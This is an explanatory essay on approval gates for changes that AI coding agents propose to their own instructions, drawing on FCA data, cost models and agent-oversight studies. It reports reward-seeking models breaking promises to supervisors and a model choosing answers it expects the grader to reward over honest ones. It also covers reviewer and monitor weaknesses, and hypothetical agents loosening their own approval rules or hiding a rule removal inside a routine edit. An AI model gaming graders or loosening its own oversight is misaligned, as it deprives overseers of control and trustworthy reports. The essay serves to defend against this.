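DORA disagrees with the boards mostly about who should review a change and how soon. It recommends that a colleague on the same team approve each change and that automated tests catch faults early. It also suggests having a program block some changes even if the colleague approves them, such as those that would raise computing costs past a threshold. The colleague's approval satisfies the common rule that nobody may approve their own change, though that rule raises harder problems when the author is an AI agent.

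### A million changes at British financial firms

In February 2021 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, published a review that used records of changes rather than survey answers alone. The records covered more than a million changes that a sample of firms had made to their live systems in 2019. The FCA found that failed technology changes accounted for a quarter of the high-severity incidents that harm consumers and markets.

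According to a summary by the law firm HSF Kramer (2021), change advisory boards (CABs) approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board hadn't rejected any. The Financial Conduct Authority wrote that this "raises questions over the effectiveness of CABs as an assurance mechanism" (as quoted by Johnston). Another law firm, Osborne Clarke, describes the boards as rubber-stamping changes.

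Pinsent Masons' *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers* gives the failure rates:

| Kind of change | Share that caused an incident |
|---|---|
| All changes | 1.6% |
| Major changes | 3.8% |
| Emergency changes | 1.5% |

If 3.8% of major changes go wrong, we should expect even a good board to approve most changes. Suppose a board reviews 100 major changes, rejects eight and approves 92, and 3.8% of the approved ones, or about 3.5, cause an incident. If all eight rejected changes would have caused incidents, the board stopped 8 of 11.5 bad changes, or about 70%. If it picked the eight at random, it stopped about 8% of the bad ones. The approval rate and the failure rate are the same in both cases.

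Weak proposals may also never reach the board, because staff who expect hard questions may test a change more thoroughly or drop it. Even a board that rejects nothing could then be preventing failures. The approval rate therefore doesn't prove rubber-stamping, but the possibility of deterrence isn't evidence that the boards worked. Deterrence also becomes less plausible the longer a board goes without rejecting anything, because staff learn that they have little to fear. A firm could look for deterrence by counting the proposals that people withdrew or rewrote before a meeting. It could also submit a few proposals with known faults and see how many the board noticed.

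Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021) reports the FCA's suggestion that boards act more as "flight control", which would mean keeping changes from colliding with one another. Boards may have been doing this job, and a board can do it well while approving nearly everything.

Emergency changes did slightly better than average even though they often get less scrutiny beforehand. The FCA suggested that people may be more alert during an emergency. Many emergency changes may also be small repairs to a fault that staff already understand, so this result doesn't show that review is unnecessary.

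Other findings favour DORA's approach. Firms that released smaller changes more often had higher success rates, as did firms that used more automation and firms whose rules for governing change had been in place for more than a year. The last result suggests that a settled process helps. These are also correlations, and firms with modern systems may find it easier both to release often and to avoid failures.

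Major changes caused about 2,600 of the 13,767 incidents, or 19%. Even a perfect review of major changes would not have prevented the other 81%, most of which came from changes that firms had considered less risky.

### Where prior review pays, and where tests and a colleague are enough

Whether a review is worth having depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the share of proposed changes that are harmful, *c* the share of those that the review catches, *L* the loss from one harmful change and *k* the cost of a review, including the delay. Review pays when

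p × c × L > k.

Suppose 2% of changes are harmful, a review catches half of them, and each review costs $200. Review then saves money if a harmful change costs more than $20,000 on average. If automated tests have already removed most of the harmful changes, and only 0.4% of the remaining changes are harmful, the threshold rises to $100,000. The loss from a website fault that staff can reverse in ten minutes will usually be far below either threshold, while the loss from a released patient record or an explosion will be far above both.

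Flixborough shows why monitoring and quick reversal can't replace advance review when failures are rare but disastrous and the harm can't be undone. The pipe held for two months, so monitoring would have recorded no failures until the day it killed 28 people. A competent engineer could have found the fault beforehand by calculating the forces involved.

That person needs the knowledge to find the fault and the power to stop the change. A signature alone is no protection, as the Challenger case showed. The surveys don't undermine this argument for review, because a count of failed software releases would hardly reflect a failure of this kind.

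For changes that are easy to reverse, the case for review by a colleague and automated tests is stronger. A colleague who works on the same code can review a change within hours and is likely to know what it affects, while a board may take a week and understand it less well. If ten changes each have a 2% chance of being faulty, a release that combines them has an 18% chance of at least one fault. Releasing them separately shows the team which change to reverse when something breaks, though it doesn't reduce the expected number of faults. Ten changes released together also form 45 pairs, and the two changes in any pair might interfere with each other.

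This approach depends on good tests. Google Cloud (2025), presenting DORA's later research on AI in software development, reports that a greater volume of changes leads to instability where teams lack strong automated tests and fast feedback. AI lets people produce changes faster, so weak tests let more faults through, and a colleague with forty changes to approve in a day may read none of them closely.

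DORA also warns against treating all changes alike, and advises teams to flag high-risk ones early for extra scrutiny. The risk depends only partly on how easily a team can restore the old version. A bank can put back last week's software in minutes, but it may not be able to recover payments that the faulty version sent to the wrong accounts. Likewise, restoring the text of a written procedure doesn't undo what people or programs did while the faulty version was in force.

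## Who should approve a change the agent proposes

Suppose an agent maintains a company's payroll software, and its instruction file requires it to run every test, which takes 25 minutes, before it saves a change. After three weeks, the agent proposes running only the tests for the files it has edited. It can show how much time the old rule takes, but it has no record of why the team wrote it. The team added the rule after an edit to the tax tables broke the printing of payslips, which nobody had thought depended on them.

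The argument for having someone else approve such a change has four premises:

1. The agent may be mistaken, or may have an interest in the result.
2. It can't reliably check itself for either.
3. Another party can.
4. The check is worth its cost.

Each premise needs some qualification, and the qualifications go a long way towards settling who the other party should be.

### Mistakes and interests

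An agent that proposes a change to its own procedures may well be mistaken, because such agents sometimes record false lessons. It could also have an interest in the change, though this is less obvious, since it gains nothing from a shorter test run, for example. Such an interest could come from training, because developers reward outputs that an automated grader scores highly, and a model can learn to aim for high scores instead of what the developers wanted.

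Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then did coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned the reverse. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%, so its beliefs about the grader mattered much less.

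The models were unfinished, and the trend varied by task. The result is relevant to approval because Højmark and colleagues count a monitor that checks a model in use as a grader, and an approver does much the same job. A model with this habit might propose whatever changes its approver tends to accept, whether or not they improve the procedure.

A second finding is that GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model, occasionally reasons without prompting about how its actions will shape future models (Højmark and Newman, 2026, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*). For example, it considers that training could reinforce a bad action taken now and make similar ones more likely later. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that this grew out of reward-seeking during training. The reasoning they describe is about training rather than instruction files, but an agent that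 can edit its own instructions has a much more direct way to shape its later behaviour.

The best objection is that these interests look harmless. GLM-5.3 appears to believe that the goals it protects are the ones its developers intended. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) quotes its statement that "dishonest hacks could poison training data". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the company doesn't currently see models pursuing their own goals in practice, and that the dangerous actions in its incident log came from models that were too eager to help.

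The premise holds despite this objection, because a mistake alone is enough to make a proposal bad. A model can also do the wrong thing with good intentions. N8 Programs describes a training task in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 knew that a published answer was wrong but suspected that the answer key would reward it. The model reasoned that training would punish an honest answer, and N8 Programs reports that it sometimes chooses the answer it expects to score well for reasons like this. Anyone who relied on the wrong answer would be misled, even if the model's motive was good.

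### Whether the agent can check itself

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. All eight models favoured their own answers, including those whose answers ranked among the weakest. The preference shrank slightly when the researchers revealed which model had written each answer, so hiding authorship does not remove it.

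Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, object that a model may favour its own wrong answer only because it can't tell that the answer is wrong. They compared models' votes on their own answers with the same models' votes on another model's answers. Only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant, though these accounted for 89.6% of the total self-preference. Ansari and colleagues held the answer constant but not the judge's ability, so part of the 1.22 places they reported could have the same explanation.

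A model that wrongly believes a dose is safe will recommend it and then approve its own recommendation. Whether it does so out of favouritism or ignorance hardly matters for approval. Likewise, the payroll agent won't discover the episode with the payslips by rereading its own proposal.

A stronger objection is that agents catch many of their own mistakes by running commands or tests. If an agent corrects a path and the command then works, the agent has good evidence for the correction. But that evidence comes from the test, and the agent's opinion of its own edit adds little. The second premise should therefore be limited to questions no test covers, such as whether a rule still has a purpose.

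An agent's explanations can also make a review less reliable. Claude Code's auto mode uses a second model to decide whether the agent may carry out an action. Anthropic shows this model the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's reasons, so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. When Anthropic included the agent's messages and the output of its tools, the reviewing model did worse on a test set of overeager actions. An agent that reviews its own proposal in the same session still has all its reasons in its context.

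### Whether anyone else can

People are independent of the agent, but they don't always read what they approve. Anthropic calls it "approval fatigue" when people face so many requests that they stop paying close attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests.

As with the review boards that approved over 90% of major changes, a high approval rate may only mean that most requests were fine. So Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The reviewing model in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

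Using the testers alongside the model would have stopped only six more dangerous commands, for a total of 943, or 89.6%. The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these figures to support a change to its own product. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. That could explain the low overall rate, but it explains the decline less well, because the stakes were the same throughout the session.

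Users pay more attention to some requests than to others. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. Users may reject a plan only because they wanted something else, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they spot danger. Still, the difference suggests that a proposed change to a procedure should be presented more like a plan, with its reasons and consequences, than like a routine permission request.

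A second model doesn't tire, and auto mode's block rate stayed flat regardless of session length. But it can lack information that a person would have. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorized, Anthropic's reviewing model missed 17%. With so few actions, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

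A second model is also less independent if it is related to the first. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), four families of openly available models judged pairs of answers, and no model judged its own. Each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge of the same family than from the other judges. Familiarity may be part of the reason, since judges found text from their own family easier to predict. A reviewer from a different developer is therefore preferable, though it may still share some of the agent's blind spots.

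The order of the options affects a model's judgment even more. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, the judges picked a different winner in 55.4% of cases. A team that asks a model to compare the old wording with the new should ask twice, once in each order, and pass the question to a person if the verdicts differ. Neither study asked models to approve changes to procedures, so they don't show how large either bias would be in that task.

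The third premise therefore holds for some checkers and not others. A person who has just clicked through fifty requests provides little check on the next one, but the colleague who remembers the payslips could reject the payroll proposal in a minute.

### Whether the check is worth its cost

The usual objection to the fourth premise is that review takes time and most changes are harmless. The experiment with paid testers suggests another objection. If people grow less careful with every request, asking them to approve forty corrected paths makes them more likely to miss the one proposal that removes a safeguard.

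As with software releases, the objection holds for small changes that are easy to reverse, but not for the payroll proposal, because an error in the payslips might not appear until the end of the month, after the company has paid people the wrong amounts. The argument therefore supports separate approval for changes whose harm could spread or last before anyone notices, and for few others.

### Five possible approvers

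An approver needs to know enough to judge the change, be independent of whoever proposed it, and have time to read it. They should also be accountable, meaning that someone can later ask why they approved the change and expect them to fix any problems it caused.

| Approver | Knowledge | Independence | Attention | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Knows the failure that prompted the change, often not the reason for the old rule | None | Steady | None |
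| Automated tests | Cover only what somebody thought to test | High, if the agent can't edit them | Steady | Falls to whoever maintains them |
| A second model | Knows what it is shown | Partial, and less within one model family | Steady | Falls to whoever chose to rely on it |
| The person using the agent | Knows the task, perhaps not who else relies on the procedure | Partial, because they want the task finished | Drops as requests pile up | For their own work |
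| The procedure's owner, or the people it affects | Most likely to know the reason and the consequences | High, though owners may defend their own text | Good if proposals are few | Full for the owner |

The payroll change should be approved by the procedure's owner, meaning the person responsible for the procedure and its results, who will have to explain the payslips. The user's consent shouldn't be enough, though people often treat it that way. The user here is the developer waiting for the tests to finish, who wants a shorter run at least as much as the agent appears to and won't have to answer for the payslips.

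The owner may not bear the consequences of a change. If the owner is a software manager and the change affects payslips, the payroll office should have a say, because its staff will handle the complaints when payslips are wrong. Toyota followed a similar principle when it left each change to the lowest level of the organization responsible for everyone the change affected.

The user can approve a change that affects only their own later sessions, but the procedure's owner should approve a change that other people or their agents will follow. Tests and a second model can reject bad proposals first, so the user and owner have fewer to review. These checks shouldn't give final approval for removing a safeguard, because a test can't cover a danger that nobody remembers, and the second model may have no more information about that danger than the agent has.

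Many procedures have no obvious owner. Shanto and colleagues found a median of one author per instruction file, so in many projects the user and the owner will be the same person. If a team shares a file that nobody maintains, the team has to name an owner first, or proposals will sit unread.

### Approving an action and approving a procedure

When a user lets an agent delete one old branch (a separate line of work in a project), they can look at the branch and see whether anyone needs it. If they approve the rule "Delete branches that nobody has touched for a month", they are also deciding about branches that don't exist yet, including one that a colleague might leave untouched while on parental leave. An agent that applies the rule forty times a day will apply it 4,800 times in 120 working days. If it is wrong once in a thousand times, about five people will lose work.

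A user's approval of one action is poor evidence that they agree to a standing procedure. Anthropic's reviewing model sometimes made this mistake, allowing a dangerous action because the user had approved a similar one earlier.

Software can make it easy to slip from approving a single action to approving a standing rule. A permission request in Claude Code can include the option "don't ask again", which turns a decision about one command into a rule for later ones. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had either chosen this option for shell commands or turned the requests off. Others write such rules by hand. By June 2026, 43% of active users of the command-line version had a rule that let the agent run anything through a general-purpose program such as Python, which in practice allows nearly any command. Many of them probably thought they were approving one kind of harmless script. Claude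 Code's auto mode suspends such broad rules while it is on.

If an agent proposes a lasting rule after a user approves an action, it should ask for approval of the rule separately, preferably not while the user is waiting for the action to finish. When it asks, it should state the rule's wording, whom the rule will affect, and at least one case in which the rule would give a bad result.

### How three products handle it

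EvoAgent, an assistant for companies in foreign trade, lets agents propose changes to skills but never make them. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *EvoAgent*, explain how the released version works:

1. The agent submits a new skill or an edit, and a program checks its form.
2. The server stores the proposal and shows the user every file it would write.
3. If the user confirms, the server applies the stored copy, so the agent can't alter the text after the user has read it.
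4. If the skill has changed in the meantime, the server refuses the update.
5. The server keeps one previous version, so the user can undo the change.

The assistant has separate skills for each user, so the person who confirms a change is also the one it affects. Zhang and colleagues checked the mechanism with 55 automated tests, but they didn't measure whether users notice bad proposals or whether the assistant improves over time.

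EvoAgent protects its memory less strictly than its skills. An agent that reviews finished sessions can write to long-term memory without asking the user. If it stored "This customer prefers quotes without insurance", later quotes could change even though no skill had changed. A team that copies this design should apply its approval rule to such notes too.

At Warp, which makes software for developers, people give feedback on an agent's work and approve the changes it proposes. *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude* (Segner, 2026) describes a base skill that does the work and an improver skill that runs on a schedule. People comment on the agent's output wherever they normally work. The improver collects these comments, compares them with what the agent did and proposes a small edit to the base skill, which a person then reviews and merges.

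In one case, the agent that sorts incoming bug reports and requests had left the label "ready to spec", which invites contributors to start planning a solution, off a request. A maintainer explained in a comment on the request what was missing and why. The improver then proposed applying the label whenever somebody describes a real problem, even if the solution's design is still undecided. The maintainer had judged one request, but the proposed rule covered all of them, so nobody could approve the general rule until the review at the end.

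Warp's team advises assuming that some feedback will be wrong and limiting whose feedback counts. It also recommends keeping a person involved in either that filtering or the final review. The final review is the safer choice, because even correct feedback can lead to an overly broad rule. Segner wrote the account for Anthropic's customer series and gives no measurements of how much the loop improved the skills.

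GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, by contrast, saves memories without anyone's approval. An agent saves one whenever it finds something likely to matter for later tasks, and cites the lines of code that support it (GitHub, 2026). Before another agent uses the memory, it reads those lines to check that the memory still fits the current code. Memories expire after 28 days, according to GitHub's January 2026 announcement. GitHub turned the feature on by default for individual subscribers in 2026 (*Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*). Repository owners can review and delete memories after they are saved.

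The case for this design is strong. An agent that checks a memory in April can tell whether it is still true, which a person who approved it in March couldn't have known. The check takes only a few quick reads of the code and happens every time, whereas a human reviewer may stop paying attention. Expiry also helps keep instruction files from growing without limit, because it removes lines whose reasons people have forgotten. A bad memory doesn't reach users directly, since people can still review the code that the agent writes with it.

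In GitHub's trial, developers also merged more of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memories (90%) than when it didn't (83%), according to Blockchain.News' *GitHub Copilot Gains Cross-Agent Memory System in Public Preview*. If an approval queue had held back most of those memories, much of that gain might have disappeared.

But the trial compared memory with no memory, not unreviewed memories with reviewed ones, so it can't show that skipping the review did any good. Checking citations also works for descriptions of the code, but not for rules about what to do. Suppose an agent saves "Skip the full test run, because it times out" and cites the setting for the time limit. The next agent can confirm that the setting exists, but not that skipping the tests is safe. GitHub's design suits facts that an agent can verify when it uses them, but a lesson that drops or loosens a rule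 should still go to the rule's owner.

### Changes to the approval rules

It is hardest to decide who should approve proposals that change the approval rules, like the earlier one to let an agent fix broken commands without asking. Some proposals change these rules only by widening a definition. Suppose the payroll agent's instruction file lets it make "routine edits" without asking, and defines these as spelling corrections and updates to file paths that have moved. If someone approves the agent's proposal to add "changes to which tests to run" to the definition, the agent can then drop the full test run without asking.

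A reviewer can check whether anything that needs approval today could go ahead without it after the change. If so, the proposal changes the approval rules.

The decision on such a change should go to someone who answers for the harm the rule guards against and whose own work the rule doesn't check. At the payroll company, that might be the head of finance. The agent shouldn't be able to approve the change, because the rule exists to check the agent. The user shouldn't either, because the rule is often slowing them down. Even the procedure's owner has an interest in loosening the rule, because they would have fewer proposals to read. Similarly, a nuclear operator decides under section 50.59 whether its own changes need prior approval, but it can't rewrite that section.

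In practice, the chain of approval can stop at whoever is ultimately responsible for the result, so it doesn't have to continue endlessly above the head of finance. These changes should also be rare, so a slow decision does little harm.

The agent may have the most evidence about whether a rule is too strict. For example, it may have submitted 300 corrected paths without a refusal. It should be free to report that, but approvals are weak evidence of safety when people approve nearly everything. The head of finance should check what happened after a sample of those changes, and have a person write any new rule.

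Changes that make an agent's rules stricter need the same approval as changes that loosen them. If an agent decides on its own to ask more often, the extra requests use up attention that people need for the important ones. An agent can pause and ask about a concerning case without making that a lasting rule.

An approval rule doesn't work if the agent can edit it. By default, Anthropic's auto mode blocks the agent's attempts to change its own permission settings. But as Anthropic first described it, auto mode allowed ordinary edits inside the project folder without consulting the reviewing model, on the grounds that people can review them later. An approval rule written in a project's instruction file may therefore be less protected than one in the settings.

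Claude Code does not automatically approve changes to certain protected files, including its own configuration, unless the user has turned permission checks off. A quarter of interactive sessions start with those checks off. Rules that forbid an action outright still apply in those sessions, so a team that wants to protect its approval rules should forbid the agent to edit the files that hold them.

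A developer who works alone is the user, the owner and the final authority, so they have no one else to ask for approval. The most they can do is decide about a single action and about the rule that blocks it at different times. If a rule blocks the agent late at night, the developer can approve that one action or leave it until morning, and decide whether to change the rule on a day when no work depends on the answer.

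## An approval gate for self-proposed changes

An approval gate is a check that a proposed change must pass before it takes effect. Research on organizations and agents suggests five requirements for a gate on an agent's changes to its own procedures.

| Finding | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Maintainers forget why a rule exists and then can't tell whether to delete it | A change record that states the reason, evidence, approver and date of review |
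| Procedures drift through small edits and lost text that nobody judges as a whole | A periodic comparison of text and behaviour with a dated baseline |
| Agents get past an obstacle and leave its cause in place | A log of workarounds that prompts a proposal |
| Correcting every bad result makes results worse | A minimum of evidence before a change |
| Reviewers who face many requests approve nearly all of them | Fewer and better-chosen reviews |

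Such a gate would already have many changes to review. *Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traced 6,957 revisions to published skills and found the signature of an AI agent or another bot on 37.6% of them. Only 0.4% of the revisions' titles named a model version, so a maintainer who switches models would rarely be able to tell from the titles which lines made up for the old model's weaknesses.

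A good change record lets a later maintainer decide whether to keep a rule without guessing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends giving each rule an owner, a reason, the failure or outcome it should affect, an event that triggers a review, and a condition for deleting it. For example, if a rule calls for short answers because the current model rambles, the condition for deleting it could be that a new model keeps its answers short without the rule.

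The agent should also predict what its change will do, as Toyota's workers do when they alter a job. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes a program that runs agents and automatically closes any proposal without a prediction. If the agent predicts that test runs will drop from 25 minutes to 10 without more faults reaching customers, the reviewer can check both claims after a month.

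The requirements partly conflict, because a workaround log produces more proposals and people review less carefully as proposals pile up. The gate therefore has to approve or reject most proposals without human review and send the rest to someone who has time to read them.

### Four tiers of change

Four questions decide how much scrutiny a proposal needs:

- Reversibility: can the team undo the edit and also whatever the agent does under it?
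- Reach: whose work will the change affect?
- Effect on intent: will the step still do what it was for?
- Effect on oversight: will the change alter what the agent may do without asking, or the tests, logs and permissions on which the gate relies?

Changes fall into four tiers based on the answers. A repair, such as a corrected path, keeps a step's purpose and is easy to reverse. A personal change affects how the agent works for one user. A shared change affects other people's work, removes or loosens a step, or could do harm the team can't undo. An oversight change affects the agent's permissions or the gate itself.

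| Tier | Approver | Test | Trial period | Rollback | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | The owner approves the class in advance, and a program checks each edit | The corrected step runs and does what the old one did | None, but a person reads a monthly sample | A program restores the old line if the step fails | Recheck when the file or command it names changes |
| Personal change | The user | Replay the failure and several cases that worked | Two weeks | The user restores the earlier version | 90 days, unless the user renews it |
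| Shared change | The procedure's owner, after hearing from the people affected | The same replay, some new cases, and a search for the old rule's reason | 30 days, on part of the work or on copies | The owner restores the text and the agent's notes | The owner reviews it after six months |
| Oversight change | Someone who answers for the possible harm and whose work the rule doesn't check | List what could now go ahead without approval, and try to misuse it in an isolated copy | 30 days, in one project | A person resets a permission that the agent can't edit | The permission lapses after 90 days |

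The choice of approvers is based on the earlier comparison of who knows enough, is independent and has time to read the proposed changes. The periods are starting points that no experiment has tested, and a team should adjust them to how often it uses the procedure.

A proposal belongs in the strictest tier that any part of it requires. *L3M* (2026), a design for agents that extend themselves, applies a similar rule to tools, classing each by its least reversible effect on a scale from read-only to irreversible. One class in between covers effects where the program can restore the agent's own files but outsiders may already have seen the result. The agent shouldn't assign the tier, because it could call a deletion a repair. A program can recognize simple repairs, and everything it doesn't recognize should go to the owner.

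During a trial, the new version can first process real cases without acting on them, then take over a small share. *Next-Generation Agentic Reinforcement Learning Systems Enable Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends both steps, along with replays of past cases, and treats rollback as routine rather than as an emergency procedure.

Rollback has to cover the agent's memories as well as the procedure file. *Layered Mutability* (2026) points out that restoring an instruction may not undo the memories an agent formed while following it. Suppose an agent follows a bad rule about refunds for three weeks and saves notes on how it handled each customer. After the team restores the old rule, the agent may still copy its handling from the notes. The team should save the notes together with the procedure before a trial, and restore both if it rolls back the change.

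A widened permission should end at its expiry date unless somebody renews it. A safeguard should stay in force past that date until somebody reviews it, because if it lapsed, nobody might notice until an accident. Some changes need a review before their expiry date. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a program that runs at the start of each session and warns the agent when somebody has changed the code but not the document that describes it.

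Soni's program applies stricter rules automatically but requires a person to approve looser ones, which keeps an unattended agent from giving itself more freedom. Lasting changes to the approval rules need a person's approval even when they make the rules stricter, because stricter approval rules take up reviewers' attention.

### Salesforce's edit limits and the Skillware release cycle

The software company Salesforce runs a gate with fixed limits on how much can change at once. In *Closing the Loop*, Sechdeva describes a skill that writes other skills, and a weekly program that uses reviewers' comments to improve it. The program runs only if people have merged at least 15 new skills and no earlier improvement is still waiting. It ranks recurring complaints by frequency and severity, then makes at most five improvements and changes at most 100 lines. Any decline in test results stops the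 update, and a person reviews any update that passes.

In the first six cycles, the program changed the skill only twice, and three cycles stopped because there was too little new feedback. Sechdeva takes this as a sign that the skill had settled. Fewer comments could also mean that reviewers had stopped reading closely, but in the next cycle, after the company had changed its conventions, they flagged the outdated guidance in five submissions, and the program corrected it.

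These limits make each update small enough to read and help prevent overcorrection. But 100 lines a week would still allow 5,200 in a year, and a single line can remove a safeguard. Salesforce also sorts changes by folder, and lets changes to evaluation datasets and bot settings through without a human reviewer if automated checks pass and all comments are resolved. If those datasets or bots help judge later proposals, changing them changes the oversight process, so these changes need more scrutiny than changes to skills.

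*Skillware* (Fan and Lan, July 2026) proposes a release cycle that runs from evidence to a proposal, an evaluation and then a governed release. An agent's edit is only a candidate until someone with authority accepts it. It then becomes a new version, with a version number, a record of its origin and a way to recover the old version, and the team monitors how it performs. Fan and Lan examined 13 existing projects and found none that met every requirement, so the full cycle remains untested.

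Salesforce's design controls the amount of change, and Fan and Lan's adds a way to trace and reverse it. The gate proposed here can use both. It could send the owner at most five proposals a week, ranked by frequency and severity, and release each accepted one as a numbered version. Repairs wouldn't count towards the limit.

### When review is worth its cost

The earlier rule for deciding whether review pays left out the good changes that a review delays or rejects. An illustrative model can include them:

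- r is the share of harmful changes that the review catches.
- p is the chance that a proposed change is harmful.
- L is the daily loss from a harmful change.
- T is the number of days until somebody discovers the harm.
- c is the cost of one review.
- g is the daily gain from a good change.
- f is the share of good changes that the review wrongly rejects.
- D is the delay in days.
- H is the horizon, or the number of days for which a good change would have been useful.

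Review pays if

r × p × L × T > c + (1 − p) × g × [(1 − f) × D + f × H].

The left side is the average loss the review prevents. The right side is what the team gives up: the reviewer's time, D days of gain on each good change that passes, and H days on each good change the reviewer rejects.

Suppose r = 0.6, p = 0.05, L = $400, T = 20, c = $30, g = $10, f = 0.05, D = 1 and H = 90. The benefit is 0.6 × 0.05 × $400 × 20 = $240. The cost is $30 + 0.95 × $10 × (0.95 + 4.5), or about $82, so the review is worth doing.

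If inattention cuts r to 0.1, the benefit falls to $40 and the review costs more than it saves. The review breaks even when r is about 0.2. The paid testers who refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands would fall below that if they reviewed procedures just as carelessly.

The largest part of the cost, $43, comes from good changes that the reviewer rejects. The reviewer's time costs $30 and the delay $9. A team can reduce the $43 by explaining its rejections. In *HarnessEvolve* (2026), a separate reviewing agent returns a rejected edit with a reason, and the agent that wrote it may revise it up to a fixed number of times. If the rejected good changes were resubmitted and approved within ten days, the cost of review in the example would fall to about $44.

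The team could also skip the review if monitoring revealed the harm after 5 days instead of 20, because the benefit would fall to $60. That holds only if the loss stops once the harm is discovered. For irreversible harm, the total loss replaces L × T. If one change in 200 would cause a $50,000 loss, the review would prevent $150 of loss on average and would still be worth its cost.

Nobody knows these quantities precisely for a real team, and p and r are especially hard to estimate. A team can estimate r by planting faulty proposals, a check that would also suit a change advisory board.

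### What tests can show

A team might hope to let a test decide and ask a person only about close calls. But an agent's results vary from run to run, and small differences take many runs to detect. Suppose the team accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. To tell success rates p₁ and p₂ apart, it needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

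runs of each version. Telling 80% from 85% takes 7.84 × 0.2875 ÷ 0.0025, or about 900 runs per version. Telling 80% from 90% takes about 200. An agent that handles forty cases a day would need 45 days to supply the 1,800 runs for the smaller difference.

Those runs can be expensive. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, estimates that detecting a ten-point drop in success rate takes about 100 runs of each kind of task. That figure fits a comparison of the new version with a known success rate of 90%. With 50 kinds of task and $5 to $15 per run, one check would cost $25,000 to $75,000. In Bhardwaj's experiments, stopping as soon as the evidence was clear reduced the number of runs by 78%. Bhardwaj also allows a check to end as "inconclusive" instead of pass or fail, which will be the correct verdict for many edits to a procedure.

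Tests of agents that revise the program around them cost even more, because each chain of revisions counts as only one observation. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) puts the cost of 126 chains at about $85,000. By its figures, that would be enough chains to detect an average gain of about three points on its benchmark.

Running both versions on the same tasks gives more information per run. Suppose the new version succeeds where the old one fails on 7.5% of tasks, and the reverse happens on 2.5%. The difference is again five points, but about 310 tasks are enough to detect it. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) built a gate on this idea in *SAGE*. The gate counts the tasks an edit fixes and the tasks it breaks, gives each broken task at least as much weight as a fixed one, and keeps the old version unless the gains are too large to attribute to chance. With equal weights, an edit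 that fixes eight tasks and breaks none would pass, but one that fixes five and breaks three would not. Under the usual rule of keeping any edit that raises the average, accepted edits broke up to 42.8% of the tasks the agent had already solved. The stricter gate reduced this to zero in the same setting.

It's less clear that stricter acceptance improves the final result. SAGE produced the best final score in all 20 of its comparisons. But in a preregistered study, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), neither of two more careful rules beat simple acceptance over whole runs. The models and tasks differed, so both findings may be right. A team has good reason to use a strict test to protect what already works, but can't count on it for larger gains.

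Hu and Tang also measured how much a score overstates performance when a system uses it to choose edits. When the system reused the same 16 test tasks in every round, its final score was 13 to 20 points higher than its performance on new tasks. With 256 tasks, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Testing the first and latest versions on 64 fresh tasks removed this bias on average, but a single estimate was still typically off by about six points. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes reusing one test set while limiting the overall risk of false acceptance across all rounds, which means each decision needs stronger evidence.

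An approval gate that replays a few past sessions can catch many harmful rules. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) let agents propose rules and had an outside program decide which to keep. Where possible, the program tested a rule by replaying up to three sessions in which the agent had failed and up to two in which it had done well. It rejected 383 rules because of these replays, including 211 that fixed the original failure but damaged something that used to work. The agents did better with this system than without it in all 16 comparisons, though only two of the differences were statistically clear. The researchers didn't test the same rules without the gate, so they can't tell how much of the gain came from the gate itself.

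The evidence required should therefore depend on the kind of change. One error with a known cause is enough to justify a repair, but a change whose effect nobody can see directly should require evidence of repeated failures and a replay of protected cases. If the result is inconclusive, the old version should stay unless the owner has a reason to change it that doesn't depend on the score.

### Four proposals from one coding agent

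Suppose four developers share a coding agent that maintains the software for an online shop, and the lead developer owns its instruction file. The agent can read the file but can't write to it. It submits one edit called "Update outdated instructions", which contains four changes:

- Correct the path to the order tests, which somebody has moved.
- Delete the line "Wait two seconds between calls to the warehouse system", because it slows the work and has no recorded reason.
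- Skip the payment tests, which take 18 minutes and timed out in 12 of the last 40 sessions.
- Add the line "Correct any out-of-date instruction without asking".

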